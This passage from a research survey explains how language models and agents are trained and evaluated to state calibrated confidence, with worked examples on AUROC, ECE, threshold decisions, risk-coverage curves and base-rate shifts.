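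Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which ask a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: rewarded for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
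| Other questions: untrained | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Other questions: rewarded for right answers only | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other questions: RLCR | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Both calibration and resolution improved, with little loss of accuracy. The gain in resolution carried over almost completely to the other questions, while the gain in calibration carried over only partly. Training on mathematics instead gave an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects, compared with 0.47 and 0.52 for a model rewarded only for right answers.

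The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model could gain resolution by noticing that information was missing. The result therefore doesn't show that it learned to spot mistakes in its own reasoning. Some resolution was also available without the new reward. In the model rewarded only for right answers, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. However, that probability was badly calibrated, and its AUROC fell to 0.60 on the other questions.

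### Hard tasks, failing attempts and late steps

An agent's confidence can predict success for several reasons, and a single AUROC does not distinguish them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. A step from a successful attempt may get a higher rating than a step from a failed one because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the step comes at a different point in the attempt.

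Hathidara separates these reasons with four versions of AUROC, which differ in the pairs of steps they compare:

| Comparison | Which steps it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Task difficulty, the quality of the attempt, step number |
| Between tasks | The same pairs, after replacing each rating with the average for its task | Task difficulty |
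| Within a task | Steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task | The quality of the attempt, step number |
| Within a task at the same step | Steps with the same number, from attempts at the same task | The quality of the attempt |

Pooled and within-task AUROC can differ widely. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once. It gives 90% confidence to every easy attempt and 10% to every hard one, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 81 pairs (9 × 9), the two are tied in 18, and the failure has the higher confidence in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90. The within-task AUROC is only 0.5, because all attempts at the same task get the same confidence and the ratings can't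 be used to tell which ones failed.

Step number can create a similar illusion within one task. Suppose one attempt succeeds after two steps, which the agent rates 80% and 70%, and another fails after four, rated 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Across the eight possible pairs of one step from each attempt, the within-task AUROC is 0.75, although the agent gave both attempts the same rating at every step they shared. Comparing only steps with the same number gives 0.5.

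The problem is serious in practice because failed attempts tend to be long. In ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps came from successful attempts, which implies that these were on average about a quarter as long as failed ones. Confidence can also change with step number for reasons unrelated to success. In all 15 combinations of model and question set that Li and colleagues tested, stated confidence rose sharply near the end of an attempt.

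### Training on recorded attempts

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recordings of its own earlier attempts in three environments: ALFWorld, the text-adventure games of TextWorld, and the simulated shopping site WebShop. The reward combined three things: choosing the same action as in the recording, giving a rating in the required format, and giving a rating close to the attempt's final outcome. The pooled AUROC rose in all three environments:

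| | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with those two factored out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence ratings did. Training still added some information, because the ratings remained informative after Hathidara removed the part that these two factors could predict. With the same correction, the untrained agent's ratings had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.53, close to chance.

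The agent probably learned less about success than the table suggests. The untrained agent often left out its rating, and Hathidara counted each missing rating as 50%, which produced many ties. On the steps where it gave a rating, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld, so part of the gain came from learning to give a rating at all. The untrained agent's token probabilities also contained useful information. In ALFWorld, a measure of how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens had an AUROC of 0.741, higher than the trained agent's confidence.

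The exact form of the calibration reward made little difference. On WebShop, six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals, while training without any calibration reward gave 0.56. One of the six, $1 - |c - y|$, isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model with a 70% chance of success maximises it by claiming 100%. This harms calibration, but AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it can stay high even when they are greatly exaggerated.

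Each game had only one recording, so these results can't show whether the agent recognised hard tasks or failing attempts.

### Training a live agent

Hathidara then trained agents in ALFWorld on their own new attempts, with six per task in each batch, and tested them on 128 other tasks. Four agents received different versions of the calibration reward. A control agent received rewards only for completing tasks and for giving ratings in the required format.

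| AUROC | Untrained | Control | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within a task at the same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607 to 0.685 |
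| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.754 | 0.742 to 0.799 |
| Step number alone, pooled, all steps | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.827 to 0.845 |

Over whole attempts, step number alone again predicted the outcome better than any agent's confidence did. It is no help at the first step, where it is the same for every attempt, and almost none over the first three, so the gains in those early steps must come from something else.

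Calibration improved far more than resolution. Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.053–0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to 0.044–0.054. A constant forecast at the base rate would have had a Brier score in the same range. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate, as average confidence fell from 48% to 8–16%. In the first three steps, where about 20% of steps came from successful attempts, the best agent's Brier score fell from 0.229 to 0.137. A constant forecast would have scored about 0.16, so roughly three quarters of that improvement required no ability to distinguish steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones.

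The clearest gain in resolution came at the first step. When the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, it gave itself a 50% chance of success at that step on all 64 tasks. It began to rank the tasks only after seeing the environment's response to its first action. The trained agents already ranked them at the first step, which could help a user who wants to hand a hopeless task to someone else before the agent spends time on it. Success among the most confident tenth of early steps also rose, from 49% to between 56 and 66%.

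Hathidara concludes that the agents learned which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. The evidence for the second part is that none of the four agents improved significantly on the within-task comparison, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test. The estimates are imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training, but the upper ends of all four intervals were only about 0.06 above the untrained agent. One calibration reward outperformed the control by 0.127 on this comparison, but that result is based on just five tasks.

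Even the gain in recognising hard tasks was modest. After three steps, the untrained agent already ranked tasks well (0.825). Only one of the four agents was significantly better, and the control reached 0.858 without any calibration reward. A user who attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence would have seen a success rate of about 35 or 36% with or without the training. Training mostly helped the agents identify the same tasks a few steps earlier than the untrained agent could.

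The other live experiments leave the question open. In TextWorld, one agent improved on the within-task comparison by 0.070 over the first three steps, but its AUROC was still near chance at 0.506, below the control's 0.517. In WebShop, success was too rare to measure resolution within tasks. In ALFWorld, a larger agent with 14 billion parameters improved by 0.032 on the pooled comparison, but the interval includes zero. Each live agent was trained only once, and another run might have given different results.

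### Why training favours hard tasks

When all six attempts at a task fail, lower confidence earns a higher reward at every step, whatever happened in the attempt, so the agent learns to be less confident about that task from the start. When all six succeed, it likewise learns to be more confident. Only tasks with mixed outcomes reward the agent for rating one attempt above another. Hathidara selected 45 training tasks on which the untrained agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, but in many batches all six attempts could still end the same way.

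Srinivasan and colleagues found that repeated attempts at the same software task usually have the same outcome, so training on such tasks would offer few comparisons between a successful attempt and a failed one. Hathidara suggests that training should include more contrasting attempts at the same task.

### Other training methods

Researchers have mostly tested other training methods on questions and mathematics problems, where the model rates a finished answer. *CALIBER* trains a model's confidence both before and after it reasons. Wang and colleagues train the model on examples before reinforcement learning, a stage they call CalibSFT. Park and colleagues train models to say whether they know an answer, and Yeom and colleagues train them to judge their own solutions. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) trains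 a model's stated confidence to match its own true-or-false judgments.

| | Calibration | Resolution | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CALIBER* | Improved | Improved | Calibration improved; resolution improved in five of six tests |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT alone | Improved | Improved | Calibration improved; resolution fell |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT before reinforcement learning | Improved | Improved | Both improved |
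| Park and colleagues | Share of "yes" replies moved closer to accuracy | Improved | Resolution improved |
| Yeom and colleagues | Mixed | Improved | Resolution mostly improved in mathematics; little change in coding |
| Hedna and colleagues | Improved | Improved in one of four models | No separate test, because training continued on each new subject |

The first row for CalibSFT compares it with the untrained model, and the second compares the same reinforcement learning with and without CalibSFT.

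### Confidence before and after reasoning

The model's first rating, given before reasoning, can reflect only the question, so *CALIBER* trains it to match the share of attempts at that question that succeed. It trains the second rating, given after the answer, to match whether that answer is right.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced ECE on mathematics problems from 0.208 to 0.028 and raised the second rating's AUROC from 0.644 to 0.806. On three new sets of questions, calibration improved more consistently than resolution. On GPQA's science questions, for example, ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093 while AUROC stayed at about 0.58. A 30-billion-parameter model improved on both measures in all three new sets.

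On the new questions, the smaller model's second rating averaged 5.0 percentage points higher than its first when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when the answer was wrong, so the reasoning seems to have added information. Some of that information may be about the difficulty of the question, because working on a problem can reveal that it is hard whichever answer the model gives. *CALIBER* samples several answers to each question, so its data could also be used for a within-question comparison like Hathidara's.

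*CALIBER* also provides a striking example of a model that learned only the base rate. One of the comparison methods trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, used in training | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.495 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.487 |

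A model would get almost exactly these calibration errors by stating 80.5% confidence on every question. Its error would be small on the mathematics problems, where the model is right 83% of the time, and very large on SimpleQA, where it is nearly always wrong. Testing on tasks with a different base rate exposes this false success even if the evaluator measures only calibration.

*CALIBER* explains how such a collapse can happen. All attempts at a question share the same target for the first rating, so if the model also writes nearly the same rating each time, the reward for that rating hardly varies and the model learns little from it. The rewards for a right answer and for the second rating vary much more and dominate the training. *CALIBER* avoids this by training the first rating alone before adding the other rewards.

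### Starting from a handful of high ratings

Wang and colleagues found a related problem at the start of training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of confidence ratings were below 50%. A model learns only from the ratings it produces, so if it almost never gives a low one, training has few chances to reinforce low ratings where they would have earned a higher reward.

They express this with a formula for how strongly training changes the model's raw score $\eta_i$ for a rating $i$:

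$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model writes the rating, $u_i$ is the average reward for it, and $J$ is the average reward over all ratings. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and can write either 95% or 30%. If it writes 30% only once in a hundred times, the push towards that rating is about 0.004. If it writes the two equally often, the push is about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

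CalibSFT widens the range of the model's ratings before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target rating halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own outcome, 1 or 0. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The average target is still 60%, but the targets also train the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. CalibSFT then trains the model on equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns ratings from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

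On its own, CalibSFT improved both calibration and resolution in mathematics. When the model was tested on new tasks, eight sets of general questions, calibration still improved (ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25) but resolution worsened (AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61). CalibSFT followed by RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.18 on these questions, compared with 0.69 and 0.31 for RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved average calibration and resolution for the four other reinforcement learning methods, both in mathematics and on the general questions.

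RLCR alone also did better than its training record suggested. Its AUROC did not rise during training but averaged 0.82 on eight sets of mathematics test questions, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

Another solution is to train a separate readout of the model's confidence instead of having the model write a number. The readout in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses the whole range from 0 to 1, while the models trained to write a number used only a handful of values. The readout's AUROC was 0.93 in mathematics and 0.87 in coding.

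### Learning what the model knows

Park and colleagues used their trivia test as a training reward. In the test, the model answers a question and separately answers "yes" or "no" to whether it knows the answer. A right answer with a "yes" earned 2 points, and a wrong answer with a "yes" earned 0. A "no" earned 1 point whether the answer was right or wrong, so the model gained nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The training method adds random noise to copies of the model's weights, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best.

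Type-2 $d'$ rose in all five open-weight models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. AUROC, calculated for three of the models, reached about 0.75.

In the most convincing test of transfer, the researchers taught a small model facts about invented events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to recognise its own failures. Its type-2 $d'$ on questions about these events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. Because the events were invented, the model could not have relied on how familiar they were from its original training. The models also scored better when they could answer "I don't know", although that score can rise simply because a model refuses more often.

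### Learning from its own judgments

Yeom and colleagues train models to answer "yes" when their own solution is right and "no" when it is wrong. Training on one set of mathematics problems raised AUROC on an easier set, GSM8K, in five of six models and left it unchanged in the sixth. Calibration often did not carry over. Qwen-3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on GSM8K, but its ECE worsened from 0.22 to 0.36. The mathematics training made little difference on coding problems, where AUROC changed by about 0.01 in the two models tested, up in one and down in the other.

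Hedna and colleagues' method needs no marked answers. It runs the P(True) self-check on the model's answer and on alternative answers, and trains the model's stated confidence towards the result of that comparison. The researchers applied it to a stream of 2,000 questions, with extra training whenever the kind of question seemed to change:

| | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after | AUROC of the self-check |
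|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 and 0.050 | 0.510 and 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 and 0.083 | 0.684 and 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 and 0.056 | 0.558 and 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 and 0.110 | 0.600 and 0.521 | 0.675 |

After training, the models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the self-check they had learned from, but much less informative about which answers were correct. The models seem to have learned how much to lower their confidence overall, but little about which answers were more likely to be wrong. Calibration also improved when the subjects came in reverse order, so the result did not depend on the original order. A user who can run the extra computation would find more errors by using the self-check directly.

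## When does calibration matter more than resolution?

A reviewer who has time to check 50 results needs only a ranking, which is why agent B was more useful than agent A in the opening example despite its inflated percentages. Calibration matters more when someone must decide whether to attempt a task at a given cost, because that decision depends on how likely the task is to succeed, not on how it ranks against other tasks. If the probabilities are wrong, relying on them can lose money even when the ranking is informative.

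### The threshold rule

Suppose that a success earns $g$, a failure costs $c$, and declining the task earns nothing. If the probability of success is $p$, an attempt earns $pg - (1-p)c$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The threshold is 50% if a failure costs as much as a success earns, and 80% if it costs four times as much. If an attempt uses compute worth $k$ whether or not it succeeds, and a success brings in $v$, then a failure costs $k$, a success earns $v-k$, and the threshold is $k/v$.

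*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with a version of this rule for programs that sort cases into two classes. The rule depends heavily on accurate probabilities, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out. The two agents show how much. The table gives each agent's total over 100 tasks if a success earns 1 and the user applies the rule to the agent's confidence:

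| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | +20 | +20 | +30 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | −25 | 0 |

When the user loses 1 for each failure, B's 90% and 70% are both above the threshold, so the user accepts all 100 tasks, earning 40 and losing 60. A's 40% is below the threshold, so the user declines everything and does better than with B, even though A gives no information about individual tasks. After B's forecasts are relabelled, the user accepts only the 50 tasks now marked 70%, earning 35 and losing 15.

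B's resolution is useful only if the threshold lies between 10% and 70%, the success rates of its two groups. Outside that range, the right decision is the same for every task, and the base rate is enough to make it. This is why recalibration would have helped with GPT's reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' study, even though the reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones. Only 35% of the patches worked. If accepting a bad patch loses as much as accepting a good one gains, a user who accepted them all would have a net loss equal to 30 bad patches per 100. Estimates close to 35% would prevent that loss because the user would reject the patches.

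A user can also keep B's labels and move the cut-off, accepting only tasks marked 90%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* also describes this method, which tries every possible cut-off on graded cases and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. It requires the same record of outcomes as relabelling, and the user has to repeat the search whenever the stakes change. With calibrated confidence, the user can calculate the new cut-off directly from the formula.

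A reviewer who has no fixed limit and must decide how much to check also needs probabilities. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and always reveals any failure, while a missed failure wastes an hour. A check is worthwhile if the chance of failure exceeds one third. B's stated confidence implies failure rates of 10% and 30%, so the reviewer checks nothing and loses 60 hours. With the relabelled confidence, the reviewer checks 50 results and loses about 32 hours, including checking time. With A's confidence, the reviewer checks everything and loses about 33 hours.

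### Contracts worth a dollar

Barkan and colleagues tested decisions of this kind in their second experiment. They offered models a series of contracts, each for one short Python problem. A model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and earned $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one. Earlier contracts, solutions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

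The researchers chose 271 problems that all the tested models had solved and 193 that none had. They then built all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, filling each position with a random problem of the right kind, so half the contracts at every position were solvable. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average, and one that predicted perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

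Several models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the share that a perfect predictor would accept. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

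Profit can rise without any gain in resolution because it depends on the confidence cut-off for accepting contracts. If $H$ is the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and $F$ the share of unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is $(H-F)/2$ dollars. Suppose its confidence follows one bell curve for solvable contracts and another, equally wide, for unsolvable ones, with means one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. With a low cut-off, it might accept 98% of solvable contracts and 84% of unsolvable ones, and earn 7 cents per contract. With a stricter cut-off, it would accept 69% and 31% and earn 19 cents with the same AUROC.

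The prompt encouraged this change by telling models that failing on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more selective in future. Although the models became more selective, they were still not calibrated at the ninth contract, when every model's average stated confidence was still above 50%.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the model's decisions followed its stated confidence. They grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far and looked for the confidence cut-off in each group that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions and were above 50%, the right threshold for maximising average profit. The researchers interpret this as risk aversion, but the same pattern would appear if the model based its decisions on a lower probability than the one it stated. In either case, a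 high cut-off partly makes up for overconfidence, since a model that succeeds half the time when it states 80% should decline contracts for which it states less than 80%.

### Penalties that barely change decisions

The stakes in these contracts never changed, so the experiment does not show whether models require more confidence when the penalty for failure is larger. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, while a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. But models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

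The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores. GPT-5 mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Applying the threshold this way corrects how a model's confidence is used to decide whether to answer, but it doesn't correct errors in the confidence itself. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average confidence of 89% and an ECE of 0.50.

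*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found the same insensitivity in 12 versions of small open models. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A model that abstains often may therefore be responding to the prompt's wording rather than to the stakes.

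### When to ask the user

An agent can also use a threshold to decide whether to ask the user a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested five models on simulated online shopping and household tasks, with details removed from half of the requests. At each step, the agent gave two ratings from 0 to 1, one for its confidence in its next action and one for how incomplete the request was. If the incompleteness rating reached a threshold, the agent had to ask for clarification.

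The same cut-off did not suit every model, evidently because a rating of 0.5 meant something different for each. On the household tasks, with a cut-off of 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the incomplete requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp asked about 98%. With a cut-off of 0.25, GPT-5.1 asked about 62% of them, and 90% of its questions were about incomplete requests. DeepSeek still asked about 98%, but only 55% of its questions were about incomplete requests.

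Matsnev also tested whether confidence in the action predicted success. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every test, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66, and Matsnev concludes that such ratings are useful for ranking but are not probabilities without recalibration. On the standard shopping and household tasks, the AUROC of GPT-5.1's last rating was between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on the prompt. The rating ranked tasks less reliably on simulations of real websites, where the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.73, and each figure comes from about 100 tasks.

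The length of an attempt can also inflate AUROC, as it did in Hathidara's experiments. Multiplying the ratings from every step gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 on the household tasks. When Matsnev replaced the ratings with random numbers, the AUROCs were still 0.92 to 0.94, because failed attempts had more steps and multiplying more numbers gave a smaller product.

### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every confidence cut-off. Coverage is the share of tasks that the user accepts, starting with those the agent is most confident about, and selective risk is the failure rate among them. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the tasks. Relabelling therefore does not change Agent B's curve. Its risk is 30% at any coverage up to 50%, then climbs to 60% at full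 coverage. Agent A's risk is 60% at every coverage.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the usual summary of this curve, the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. The area is 0.39 for B and 0.60 for A, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would still score 0.23, because 60 of the 100 tasks fail. So the area, like the Brier score, depends on the base rate as well as on resolution.

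The curve and the threshold together determine the profit. If $\kappa$ is the coverage, $\rho$ the selective risk and $t = c/(c+g)$ the threshold, the average profit per task is

$$(c+g)\,\kappa\,(1 - \rho - t)$$

At equal stakes, B earns 2 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.20 per task at half coverage and loses 0.20 per task at full coverage. Resolution determines which points are on the curve, and calibration determines whether a user who follows the threshold rule ends up at a good one.

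The error rate at one coverage level, meaning the share of questions the model answers, can be more useful to a user than the area under the whole risk-coverage curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports a test of Qwen-7B on questions about common misconceptions, with the total log-probability of the answer as the confidence score. The error rate was 37.5% at 80% coverage and 25.7% at 50%. A user who can tolerate an error rate of 30% could use the model at 50% coverage but not at 80%.

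### When the base rate changes

A relabelling rule is accurate only for tasks like those used to derive it. Suppose B moves to harder work and succeeds on 40 of 400 tasks. It still gives its higher label to 35 of the 40 successes and to a quarter of the failures, which is now 90 tasks. Its AUROC is still 0.81, but only 28% of the tasks with that label succeed (35 of 125). A user who trusts the old correction reads the label as a 70% chance of success and accepts all 125 tasks. If each success gains one unit and each failure loses one, the user has a net loss of 55 units.

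If nothing but the base rate has changed, there is an exact repair. Let $\bar{s}$ be the old base rate and $\bar{s}'$ the new one. Then the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\bar{s}'/(1-\bar{s}')}{\bar{s}/(1-\bar{s})}$$

In the example, the odds of the base rate fall from 2/3 to 1/9, a factor of six. The odds for the higher label fall by the same factor, from 7/3 to 7/18, which is a probability of 28%. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) attributes the correction to Saerens and colleagues (2002) and adds that if anything besides the base rate has changed, the correction still moves probabilities in a consistent direction but is no longer exact.

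Other things usually do change. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, recalibrated Qwen3-14B's P(True) on 500 questions from TriviaQA and released an answer only if the result exceeded 65%. They then applied the same correction to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions:

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 40.2% | 21.2% |
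| Errors among the answers | 23.0% | 63.2% |
| Average score (right +0.35, wrong −0.65) | +0.048 | −0.060 |
| AUROC of P(True) | 0.78 | 0.65 |

If the probabilities had been right, fewer than 35% of the released answers would have been wrong. AUROC also fell, so a change in the base rate cannot be the only cause. The automatic marking rejected some correct answers, so the measured error rates are too high. A separately trained scorer had a much better AUROC on NQ-Open (0.79), but at the same threshold 45.7% of its released answers were wrong and it still lost points. Unadjusted P(True) lost far more points, so the imported correction was still better than none.

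A correction fitted on one set of questions may not work on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one correction worked well on the data used to fit it but did worse than raw token probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics problems. The direction of the move also matters. Moon found that a correction fitted on TriviaQA made models answer too often on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, and at a threshold of 75% they did worse than if they had never answered. A correction fitted on PopQA made them too cautious on TriviaQA, which is less dangerous but makes them miss opportunities.

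Averages can hide this risk. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested text classifiers while varying how common each class was. With a fixed confidence cut-off, the error rate among accepted predictions rose little on average, but by 35 percentage points in the worst case.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) evaluates a program that reads a coding agent's first steps and stops the run once it is 95% sure of success or failure. Cao tested the program on each of ten agents after training it on the other nine. When it predicted failure, its confidence was 10.6 percentage points too high on average. Correcting for each new agent's success rate reduced this to 4.2 points. But the published counts imply that nearly all of the improvement came from one agent that never fails in the data,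 so the correction cut its predicted probability of failure to zero. After correction, confidence in GPT-5 mini's success was still 14 points too high. Cao also calculated the correction from the new agents' actual results, which a user would not have in advance.

A user who gives an agent a new kind of work should therefore grade some results before relying on an old threshold. Grading about twenty accepted results would usually expose an error as large as B's, since 14 should succeed if the true success rate is 70%, but only five or six if it is 28%. Fitting a new correction takes more graded results. Moon recalibrated OLMo 3 7B's P(True) for a threshold of 75%, where a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains. The model averaged −0.04 points per question with 100 graded examples, 0.02 with 200, and 0.04 with 2,540, compared with −0.89 without recalibration.
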